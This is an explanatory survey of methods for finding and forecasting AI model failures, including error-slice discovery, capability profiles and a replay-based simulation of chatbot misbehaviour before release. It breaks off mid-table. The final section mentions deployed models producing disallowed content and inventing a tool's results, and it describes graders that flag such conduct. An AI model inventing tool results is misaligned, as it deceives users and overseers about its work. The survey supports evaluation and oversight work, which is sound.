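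The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty columns with five values each give about 147,000 slices with up to three conditions. SliceLine, the method of Sagadeeva and Boehm, can still search such a space exactly, because adding a condition to a slice can only remove examples. If a slice is already too small, so is every slice within it, and the algorithm can skip them all. It ranks the rest by

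score = *α* × (lift − 1) − (1 − *α*) × (1/*p* − 1)

where *p* is the slice's share of the data and *α* sets how much lift matters relative to size. With *α* = 0.95, a slice with 10% of the data and a lift of 6 scores 4.3. A slice with 1% of the data and a lift of 10 scores only 3.6, so it ranks lower despite its higher error rate.

The results are easy to understand because each slice comes with a description. But the search cannot find a slice that depends on an unrecorded property, such as the presence of a chest drain. Someone who already suspects that a property matters can add a column for it. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a second network to detect drains in a large X-ray dataset and discarded the images for which its predictions were uncertain.

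### Clustering in a learned representation

Images and text can also be grouped by similarity, without any recorded attributes. The 2022 paper *Domino* introduced a widely used method of this kind, which Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* explains in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate network, such as CLIP, turns each image into an embedding. CLIP learned from images and text together, so a picture of a racing car and the words "racing car" get similar embeddings.
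2. **Slice.** Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. Each group has a typical embedding, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions.
3. **Describe.** For each group with many errors, Domino looks for the phrases whose embeddings are closest to it.

In the second step, the probability that an example belongs to group *j* is proportional to

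*π_j* × *P_j*(embedding) × [*P_j*(true label) × *P_j*(prediction)]^*γ*

where *π_j* is the group's size and *γ* sets how much the label and prediction count. Suppose that an image of a car is equally close to two groups of the same size, and that 90% of the images in each group show cars. The model recognises a car in 10% of the first group's images and 90% of the second's. If it missed this car and *γ* is 1, the image belongs to the first group with 90% probability. Similar images can therefore end up in different groups if the model handles them differently.

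Domino's results suggested that a standard image classifier had trouble with racing cars and with photographs taken inside cars. To measure how often the method works, the researchers trained 1,235 models to do badly on slices they had chosen in advance. Domino recovered only 36% of these slices, though it was the best method they tested.

They also found that CLIP-style embeddings worked much better than the tested model's own representations. One reason may be that training makes a network discard details that seem irrelevant to its task. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering in the model's own representation can miss errors that depend on those details. But an outside network such as CLIP can group images by differences that had no effect on the tested model.

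The model's own representation can still be useful. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng et al., 2024) used it to investigate why models detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than the other. The slices with the best and worst performance had different shares of chest drains, and the model was more confident of a collapsed lung when an image showed a drain. In one dataset, drains appeared in 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung and 14.7% of the women. The performance gap was no longer statistically significant when the men and women in the test set had equal shares of drains.

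They then searched for errors on another lung condition, atelectasis, and noticed wires from heart monitors in the images. Among healthy examples, 95% of the images they checked from the worst slice showed wires, compared with 10% from the best slice. Because of the search, they had to label only 400 images to check this. They didn't repeat the balancing test for the wires, so it is less certain that the wires explain the errors.

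### Grouping errors by their cause

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, define a coherent slice as one in which the predictions are "wrong for the same reason". Their method, InfEmbed, looks for the reason in the training data. It estimates how much the loss on a test example *z* would change if the developer removed a training example *z*′ and retrained the model:

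influence(*z*′, *z*) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, which measures how much the loss on an example changes when each parameter changes slightly, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the model's current parameters. InfEmbed compresses the influences on each test example into a short list of numbers, then clusters the lists. Two errors fall in the same cluster if the same training examples pushed the model towards them.

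The method can also list the training examples that most harmed the model's performance on a slice. One slice of an image classifier's errors contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The most harmful training images all showed the hand of a clock or similar dial, which looks a bit like a thin snake. In another test, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues added an artificial mark to every training X-ray from one age group so that the model would rely on the mark. InfEmbed found the resulting errors, and about 80% of the training examples it listed as most harmful had the mark.

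A slice found this way may be hard to use for prediction. On a set of 7,600 news articles, the model made 475 errors, and InfEmbed put about 92% of them into nine slices where accuracy was 3%. InfEmbed could separate errors from correct answers so well because it used the true labels. Nobody has the true label of a new article, so a forecaster needs a description of the slice that works without it. One slice contained 45 business articles that the model had classified as world news, perhaps because they named countries. The model got every article in that slice wrong, but it may correctly classify most business articles that name a country.

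Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, look for the cause of errors inside the model. Their method works on image classifiers that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as a bird's size, and then choose a label from those concepts alone. It clusters the model's errors by the concepts involved, which separates mistakes in predicting the concepts from mistakes in choosing the label. These need different remedies. In a task that required adding two handwritten digits, one cluster came from misreading a 3 as a 2. In another, the model read both digits correctly but got the sum wrong because that combination of concepts was rare in training.

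Konforti and colleagues compared methods on datasets with known weak spots. They measured precision at 10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical examples that belong to the known weak spot. CB-SLICE scored 0.83 on Waterbirds and 0.84 on CelebA, while Domino scored 0.62 and 0.64. Part of the advantage probably comes from clustering only the errors, while the other methods also have to sort the correct answers. CB-SLICE needs a model of this special type and a good list of concepts, so a developer could not apply it directly to an ordinary chatbot.

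### Compact slices and conflicting benchmarks

Yu and colleagues make coherence part of what the algorithm maximises. They connect each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding, which gives a network of similar examples. A slice is compact if its members have many connections to one another. The algorithm, MCSD, gives each example a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

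Σᵢ *wᵢℓᵢ* + *λ* Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*

where *ℓᵢ* is the loss on example *i*, and *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if *j* is one of *i*'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours examples with high losses, the second favours examples that are close together, and *λ* sets the balance. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small. In a model that detects pedestrians and traffic lights, MCSD picked out photographs taken at night. The examples with the highest losses showed no obvious pattern on their own.

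Both InfEmbed and MCSD beat Domino on a benchmark built from the models that Domino's developers had trained to fail. The table gives precision at 10 on natural images for three kinds of planted weak spot.

| Method and study | Misleading correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino, in Wang, Adebayo and colleagues | 45% | 40% | 60% |
| InfEmbed, in the same study | 55% | 65% | 67% |
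| Domino, in Yu and colleagues | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| MCSD, in the same study | 47% | 61% | 61% |

Domino's scores differ by 8 to 13 points between the two studies, about as much as most of the reported improvements over it. Rankings also change with the benchmark. PlaneSpot came last of four methods in Yu and colleagues' tests, but Wang, Adebayo and colleagues found that it did much better than Domino on synthetic images. These results don't show which method would work best on a new dataset. A developer could plant a few weak spots in their own data and see which method finds them.

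### Language models

These methods carry over most easily to language models that classify text. Yu and colleagues tested a model that labels online comments as toxic or not. It caught 61% of toxic comments overall but only 25% in the slice that MCSD found. In the slices that three other methods found, it caught 46% to 56%. After reading a sample, they concluded that the model tends to miss toxic comments that also defend minority groups.

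*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) involves a person in the search. Its example is GPT-5 answering that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because Montreal is colder. An algorithm could propose similar questions, and a person would confirm which ones show the same mistake. The algorithm learns from each reply and then selects the examples it classifies with the least confidence for the person to check next.

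The experiment used comments that people had already sorted into groups, such as comments that readers disagreed with. The best version of the method recognised members of that group with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, or 2% of those available. Choosing examples by uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random. But accuracy can be misleading here, because if a fifth of the comments belonged to the group, a program that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. Recognising a group that people have already defined is also easier than finding a new one.

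When a model writes free text, there is often no single right answer to count errors against. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing two models. For each word in about 80 million words of text, it records an embedding of the word's context and the probability each model gave the word. A sparse autoencoder then finds groups of words that one model predicts better than the other.

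The usual baseline is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text on average. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 9.9, clearly better than its chat version's 13.9. Yet the chat version was better on 17 of the 26 groups the method found, many of them involving narrative style and common phrases. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of equal size had nearly equal perplexity but differed on more groups than any other pair.

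Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether these differences also appeared in text that the models wrote. They chose eight strings, such as tabs and commas, and predicted which model would use each more often. Six of the eight predictions were confirmed at the 5% significance level, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. A developer could use this approach to find where a new model differs from its predecessor, but a difference in predicting words is not necessarily an error.

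### False discoveries

If a developer tests 200 slices at the 5% level and the model is equally good on all of them, about 10 will still appear to be weak spots by chance. If 20 of the 200 are real weak spots and the test detects 80% of them, the developer will find about 16 real weak spots and 9 false ones, so more than a third of the findings will be wrong.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *p*-values of all *L* slices from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *r* for which

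*p*₍ᵣ₎ ≤ *q* × *r*/*L*

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks *m* slices from smallest to largest *p*-value, finds the largest *r* for which the *r*th *p*-value is at most *rq*/*m*, and reports the first *r* slices. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the average share of false findings at or below *q*. With 200 slices and *q* = 10%, a lone finding would need a *p*-value of at most 0.0005, while the twentieth of twenty findings would need only 0.01. Slice Finder uses a different rule that starts with a fixed allowance for false findings. Each test uses up part of the allowance and each significant result restores some, so Slice Finder tests the most promising slices first.

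Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose setting the threshold with decoys, which are artificial slices that can be related to the errors only by chance. Their procedure, JANUS, has five steps:

1. Choose a list of yes-or-no properties before looking at the errors, and split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, calculate the gap in error rate between discovery examples with and without it.
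3. Make decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes-or-no labels among the examples. This keeps each slice the same size but breaks any link with the errors.
4. Find the smallest gap *τ* for which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%, and keep the properties whose gaps are at least that large.
5. Recalculate those gaps on the holdout set. Report a property only if its gap has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

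The estimate in the fourth step is

(*L*/*K*) × *D*(*τ*) / *R*(*τ*)

where *L* is the number of real properties, *K* is the number of decoys, and *R*(*τ*) and *D*(*τ*) are how many of each have a gap of at least *τ*. Suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and that six properties pass. If 12 decoys also pass, one would expect 0.6 of the 10 properties to pass by chance. That is 10% of the six, so the threshold is just acceptable.

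Repantis and colleagues tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with three sets of questions. In the first, the model had to find a code by following links between tables, and they made some questions need more steps than others. The other two were samples from the public benchmarks MuSiQue and LongBench v2. They also ran simulations to measure how often the procedure reports a pattern when none exists, and how often it confirms a real gap of 10 points.

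| | Questions | Properties tested | Confirmed | Chance of any false report if nothing is real | Chance of confirming a real 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 10 | 6 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 0 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 0 | 8.5% | 1.5% |

Five of the six confirmed properties involved the longer chains of links, where the error rate was 65%, compared with 7.5% for shorter chains. These five all describe the same weak spot. The sixth was that the error rate was lower when the relevant rows came late in the tables.

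On LongBench v2, SliceLine found combinations of properties with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with the model's overall rate of 51%. A developer might well have acted on these, but JANUS did not confirm any of the properties it tested on this benchmark. In a separate split of the same data, one property was associated with a 36-point difference in error rate on the discovery set but only a 5-point difference on the holdout set.

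The errors may not have been random, even though JANUS confirmed no properties, because with so few questions it would have missed almost any moderate weak spot. To have an 80% chance of confirming a weak spot, it needed a true gap of about 36 points on the first two sets and about 46 points on LongBench v2.

The decoys added little, since Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six properties and gave fewer false reports in the simulations. The holdout check more than halved the chance of a false report for both methods. A developer could therefore use the standard test and put the effort into collecting more examples. To distinguish a slice with an 8% error rate from a known average of 4%, with 80% power at the 5% level, they would need roughly 230 examples from that slice. If they tested 200 slices and divided the significance level by 200 to correct for the number of tests, they would need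 about 560.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Even if a group of errors is real, someone still has to work out what its members have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, by Johnson and colleagues, tested how well people do this. Fifteen computer science students were given slices of photographs on which a model had often failed to detect an object. For each slice, they saw 20 images and described the group on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected other images that fitted the description, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than usual for that object.

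| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and a developer who acted on those could spend money collecting unnecessary data.

Coherent slices did not help people avoid this mistake. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all slices from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for errors and so return an unrepresentative sample of each group. Suppose a model misses 5% of stop signs in all weather, including 50 of the 1,000 in snow. An algorithm could collect 20 of those 50 into a coherent slice of snowy stop signs, even though snow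 does not raise the error rate.

People also disagreed about what they saw in the slices. Three students looked at each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices the algorithms produced. In one case, they agreed that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of slices, all three gave different descriptions. A developer could ask several people to describe each slice and test every description on new examples, including ones the model got right.

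### What a search cannot find

All these methods sort examples the developer already has. As Wang, Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge, the held-out data must contain the kind of error the developer wants to find. If every collapsed lung in the X-ray test set had come with a drain, no search of that set could have revealed that the model missed collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

The labels also have to be right. In the news dataset, one of InfEmbed's worst slices contained 139 articles, mostly about technology companies. The model had classified them as business, which was arguably a better answer than their label, science and technology. The X-ray labels in CXR14 came from the text of radiologists' reports, and nobody checked them image by image. The share of collapsed lungs with a drain is also uncertain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put it at 80% in their test set, but it is less than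 50% according to the labels that Olesen and colleagues used for the same dataset.

A developer can write or generate examples to fill gaps in the held-out data, as the SURF tool does for chatbots.

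## Predicting failures on new tasks from a capability profile

When users bring a kind of task that nobody has tested, the forecaster has no past errors to search and needs some property of the model that carries over from old tasks to new ones. A capability profile, which estimates the model's level on each of several abilities, is meant to be that property. If the forecaster also knows how much of each ability the new task requires, they can compare those requirements with the model's levels.

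People's intuitions about what a model can do are a poor substitute for a capability profile. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies of these intuitions. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that people who had already used a language model tended to overestimate how well it would do next, particularly with larger models and high stakes. Carlini (2024) found that people were only slightly better than chance at predicting how GPT-4 would perform. Zhou, Schellaert and others (2024) reported that people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer whether or not it was right.

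One likely reason is that a model can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that an employer can assume any adult applicant has basic skills of perception, reasoning and communication. The employer can't take any of these for granted in an AI system, however impressive its other skills are.

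### Why one average predicts little

DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Someone who knows only this figure has to give every AIME problem the same 79.8% chance of success, however hard it is. This forecast of which problems the model will fail has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

The average, like an overall error rate, changes with the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, answered 62% of a set of natural-science questions correctly, but Zhou and colleagues point out that its score would drop below 40% if the test repeated the hardest questions many times.

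Two tests with similar names can differ greatly in difficulty. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's article about the research, reports that one model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second is much more demanding. Many tests also require abilities that their names don't mention. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with what their questions require. By the team's criteria, nine measured none of the intended abilities.

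### Scoring what a question demands

ADeLe, a method from Zhou and colleagues, describes each question by its demand levels, which are scores for how much of each ability it requires. Of the 18 scales, eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two are atypicality, which is how unusual the question is, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. Atypicality is related to how often similar text occurs in the training data, but ADeLe estimates it from the question's text instead of counting occurrences.

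Each scale runs from 0, where the question doesn't require the ability, to 5 or above. A written rubric describes every level and gives three examples. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. This puzzle might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can answer a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question, and so on. ADeLe also records how hard the answer is to guess. With four options, a random guess is wrong 75% of the time.

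GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its scores, five members of the research team rated a sample of 900 questions, with three raters per question, and discussed their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 generally counts as good.

The questions are tidier than most real requests. Zhou and colleagues chose tasks with one objectively right answer and excluded tasks that call for long passages of text. They then dropped more than a quarter of the sampled questions, mostly because the official answer looked wrong, the wording was ambiguous, or two automatic graders disagreed about a response.

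### Estimating a model's abilities

To estimate an ability, Zhou and colleagues plot the model's success rate against the demand level. They use only questions in which no other demand is higher than the one they are plotting. Otherwise, a question that needed a little logic and a great deal of medical knowledge could make a model look bad at logic. They then fit a logistic curve, which has the form

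*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*a* − *d*)))

Here *d* is the demand level, *k* is the steepness of the curve and *a* is the model's ability. When the demand equals the ability, the predicted chance of success is 50%. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. If *k* were 1, its predicted chance of success would be 79% at level 3 and 33% at level 5. Repeating the hardest questions would lower its average score but would not change these estimates.

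The more steeply a model's success rate falls as demand on a scale rises, the more useful that scale is for prediction. Success fell sharply between low and high demands on attention, so that scale separates likely successes from likely failures quite well. Success fell much less steeply as demands on knowledge of the social sciences rose.

The 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested had clearly different capability profiles. Larger models generally had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on logic and quantitative problems. They also did better on questions about other people's beliefs, though the test included only about 300 such questions. A small reasoning model and a large ordinary one are therefore likely to fail on different questions, even if their average scores are close.

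For strong models, the ability scores depend heavily on an assumption. Few questions are at level 5, and the best models still answer many of those correctly, so the data don't show where their success rate would fall to 50%. Zhou and colleagues make the fitted success curve fall by adding an artificial point with zero success at level 20, and they give this point half the total weight in the fit.

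### Working through one question

One medical question in the set is about a 58-year-old man. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on all 18 scales. The table shows the model's chance of success if each demand were the only one, calculated using the logistic curve with *k* = 1.

| Demand level | Scales | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Applied sciences (including medicine) | 27% |
| 4 | Natural sciences | 50% |
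| 3 | Comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality | 73% |
| 2 | Attention, finding relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume | 88% |
| 1 | Expression, knowing what one knows | 95% |
| 0 | The other five | 98% |

The forecaster has to combine these into one prediction. Zhou and colleagues offer a simple formula, a kind of average:

*P* = [(*p*₁^*r* + *p*₂^*r* + … + *p*₁₈^*r* + *g*^*r*) / 19]^(1/*r*)

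The *p*s are the chances for the 18 demands, and *g* is the chance of guessing the answer. A lower *r* gives the weakest abilities more influence. Of the three values of *r* tried, 0.25 ranked questions best. If guessing never works, the formula gives this model a 66% chance of answering correctly.

Now suppose the model is weak in medicine, with an ability of 1 in applied sciences and 4 in everything else. Its chance on that demand alone falls from 27% to less than 2%. But the overall prediction falls only to 60%, because the formula lets the other 17 scales compensate. A 60% chance is hard to believe for a question that requires expert medical knowledge.

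Prunty and colleagues use a rule that gives much more weight to the weakest ability. In a simplified form, without the baseline term that they estimate from data, it is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *M*), where *M* is the average of exp(*d* − *a*) over all demands above 0

A large shortfall on one scale makes that scale's exponential term large enough to dominate the average. This rule gives the first model a 69% chance and the second 18%. The two rules nearly agree on the model with even abilities but differ by 42 percentage points on the one with a gap in its knowledge. The second case matters most to a forecaster looking for weak spots, but the profile alone doesn't determine which rule is right.

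### How accurate the forecasts are

An assessor is a second model that learns from data how a task's demands relate to the first model's success, so nobody has to choose a rule in advance. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on that model's past results. The inputs were the 18 demand levels and the measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

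They compared it with two assessors that don't use named abilities. One was a random forest that used the average of the question's word embeddings. The other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training.

The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual success rates across ten bands of predicted probability, weighted by the number of questions in each band. All figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

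| Test questions | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1 points) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, a forecaster who only wants to rank questions gains nothing by using demand levels instead of fine-tuning. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* calls the advantage in ranking marginal even on new tasks. The difference in calibration is larger, which matters when the forecaster has to estimate how often the model will fail.

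On new benchmarks, the assessor with word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. For GPT-4o, its AUROC was 0.40, so it tended to predict a higher chance of success on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right. It may have learned a spurious link between vocabulary and easy questions in the training benchmarks.

The demand-based assessor also lost accuracy on new benchmarks, where a quarter of the time it gave a question the model failed a higher chance of success than one the model answered correctly. The drop was largest for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the range of training questions and a shortage of very hard ones. Because o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly,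 the stronger models of 2026 would leave an assessor even fewer failures to learn from unless someone adds harder questions.

The Microsoft article says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure seems to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean 88% of the predictions are right.

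A forecaster may not need all 18 scales. With six inputs, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the formal sciences and the measure of guessing, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.74, almost the same as with all of them. With only atypicality, volume and the measure of guessing, it was 0.64. The cognitive and knowledge scales therefore improve predictions on new benchmarks, although many of them overlap.

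### Whether the named abilities are what helps

Some of the demand-based assessor's advantage could come from having a stronger model read the questions, so the comparison doesn't show that naming abilities improved the forecasts. The assessor used GPT-4o's scores for every question, while the fine-tuned Llama model was much smaller than GPT-4o and averaged word embeddings discard word order. A fairer test would have GPT-4o estimate the chance of success directly, or fine-tune a model of similar strength on the question text.

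Assessors that don't use named abilities have worked well in other studies. According to Zhou and colleagues' review, a small language model trained to predict a larger one's failures caught nearly half of them before the larger model ran. Such predictions could help a developer decide which requests a person should check. Another assessor predicted success on more than 100 tasks better than the tested models' own confidence did. These methods need only past questions and results, so developers don't have to write rubrics or pay to run a model that applies them.

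The drawback is that a low predicted chance of success comes with no explanation. Demand levels let a developer see that a model will probably fail a question because it requires more medical knowledge than the model has. The developer can then look for other tasks with the same demand and describe the weak spot before anyone has collected errors from it. The explanation could still be wrong because demands tend to rise together. A random forest may predict failures from a high demand for abstraction when the cause is a lack of logical reasoning.

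The demand-based assessor also takes much less compute to train, once someone has scored the questions. Training it for one model took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned assessor.

### Adding tendencies to the profile

To include tendencies such as caution, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues turn their range of acceptable tendency into a formula. Each question has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. If *σ* stands for the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), the chance of success for a model with tendency *θ* is

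*P* = *σ*(*k*(*θ* − *l*)) × *σ*(*k*(*u* − *θ*)) / *σ*(*k*(*u* − *l*)/2)²

The first factor is low if the model has too little of the tendency, and the second is low if it has too much. The denominator makes the chance 100% in the middle of the range. If there is no upper limit, the formula reduces to the ordinary ability curve, so it covers both abilities and tendencies.

For the earlier choice between a guaranteed $10 and two gambles, the limits for risk aversion are about −3 and 1. With the default steepness, a model with a risk aversion of −1 would certainly choose well. Its chance of choosing well would fall to 54% at 1 and 17% at 2.

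The width of the range depends on what is at stake in the question. Suppose a model prefers red to blue and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red could make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference would. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the curve steeper for narrow ranges, so a small change in tendency has a larger effect when the pots differ by $1 than when they differ by $100.

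GPT-4.1 set the limits for each question, using rubrics with levels from −3 to 3. The researchers then pushed models towards one extreme or the other and estimated the models' tendencies from the results. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. This is encouraging, but the questions were deliberately easy, and on harder tasks other causes of failure would make the tendencies harder to measure.

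### Putting the scales in human terms

ADeLe's levels are supposed to indicate how rare an ability is among people, but the original rule of thumb came from rough education statistics. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, recalibrate the levels using people's actual test results. If a share *p* of the world's population could answer a question, its level is

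*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where the base *B* is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. A question that 5% of people can answer is at level 1.3 if *B* is 10, but at level 2.2 if *B* is 4. Romero and colleagues estimate *B* separately for each scale, because a step up in reasoning may not be as rare as a step up in knowledge.

The data come from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. The people who took these tests don't represent the whole world, so a language model adjusts the results for factors such as age, access to education and how much people forget after leaving school. To check the method, Romero and colleagues had the model predict the results of a whole sample from those of one subgroup. With the best prompts, the predictions had low errors and mostly ranked the questions correctly by difficulty. However, this only tests predictions about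 people who took the tests, and most of the world's adults did not.

On the recalibrated scales, AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. The recalibration could help someone who would otherwise judge a model by what it knows. It would do little to improve the random forest's forecasts, because decision trees use only the order of the levels, and a new base stretches or shrinks a scale without changing that order. It would change the two formulas for the medical question, which compare distances across scales.

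### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues built a separate profile for deciding which jobs to give an AI system. They started with 18 abilities, such as planning, working memory and understanding other people, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash score about 19,500 benchmark questions on each ability. They dropped two abilities because the two models' scores for them barely agreed. Many of the remaining 16 nearly always occurred together, so the researchers merged the 16 into eight.

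Some demands appear at a low level in almost every question, which makes it hard to tell whether they caused a failure. Every question required language, and 97% required it at level 1 or 2. A model that fails one of these questions may have poor language skills, or it may lack one of the other abilities the question requires. There are no questions without a language demand for comparison, and hardly any with a high one.

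To test whether the method could still estimate such abilities, Prunty and colleagues simulated the answers of 20 artificial systems whose abilities they had set. The correlation between true and estimated language ability was 0.67 when they combined abilities by simple averaging and 0.90 when they used the rule that emphasises the weakest ability. They chose this rule partly for that reason, although it made another ability, instrumental reasoning, harder to estimate. Because the simulation used the same rule to generate and analyse the answers, it shows only that the method works if real tasks follow that rule, which nobody has yet established.

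The problem matters more when a forecaster moves to harder tasks. Six systems from Google and OpenAI had an average estimated language ability of 4.0, but almost none of the questions demanded language ability above level 3. That estimate is an extrapolation from easier questions, so it is weak evidence about a job that requires exceptionally good writing.

All six systems were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects. Scores differed more between abilities than between systems. One exception was planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37. Averaging over all eight abilities would partly hide this gap.

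To match systems to work, 410 employees chose the five most important activities in their jobs and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the abilities it needs. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability scores, weighted by these points. Suitability is useful for choosing what to try first, but it doesn't predict the failure rate. The employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required, so a system could score high and still fall short of what the job needs. Most activities also relied on the same few abilities, including planning, memory and language, which limits how well the scores can distinguish between activities.

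### Two models with the same index score

Epoch AI, a research group, combines benchmark results into a single index of ability using item response theory, which estimates models' ability and tests' difficulty together. The ADeLe Team objects that the scale changes when someone adds new models or benchmarks, and that one number can't represent several abilities.

Suppose two models have the same index score, but one does much better on a company's own work. Someone relying on the index would have expected similar quality from both. A capability profile could reveal the difference in advance if the work depends on an ability that only one model has at the necessary level.

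An ability profile would be less useful if the weaker model could do the work but settled for its first attempt, because settling is a tendency and the profile measures abilities. Zhou and colleagues also left tasks such as writing long reports out of ADeLe's questions, so it is untested on that kind of work. To test the approach properly, the company would have to score the demands of its tasks, profile both models on other tasks, and predict the gap between the models before grading their work.

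## Forecasting how often each failure will occur after release

How many failures occur after release depends on what users ask as well as on which tasks the model handles badly. OpenAI's deployment simulation replays past conversations with a new model to estimate the rate of each failure before release. It works only for failures common enough to turn up in the sample, so researchers have also looked for ways to extrapolate to rarer ones.

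### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody has listed yet.
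4. They add any new kinds to the list and freeze the instructions for each grader, a language model that decides whether a reply shows a particular misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation does not capture how users would respond. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

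The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

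The main test was on GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day, so the final forecasts were blind to the results, though not made entirely before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Results for direction and rate

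A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases.

| Actual change in the rate | Cases | Simulation got the direction right | Challenging prompts got it right |
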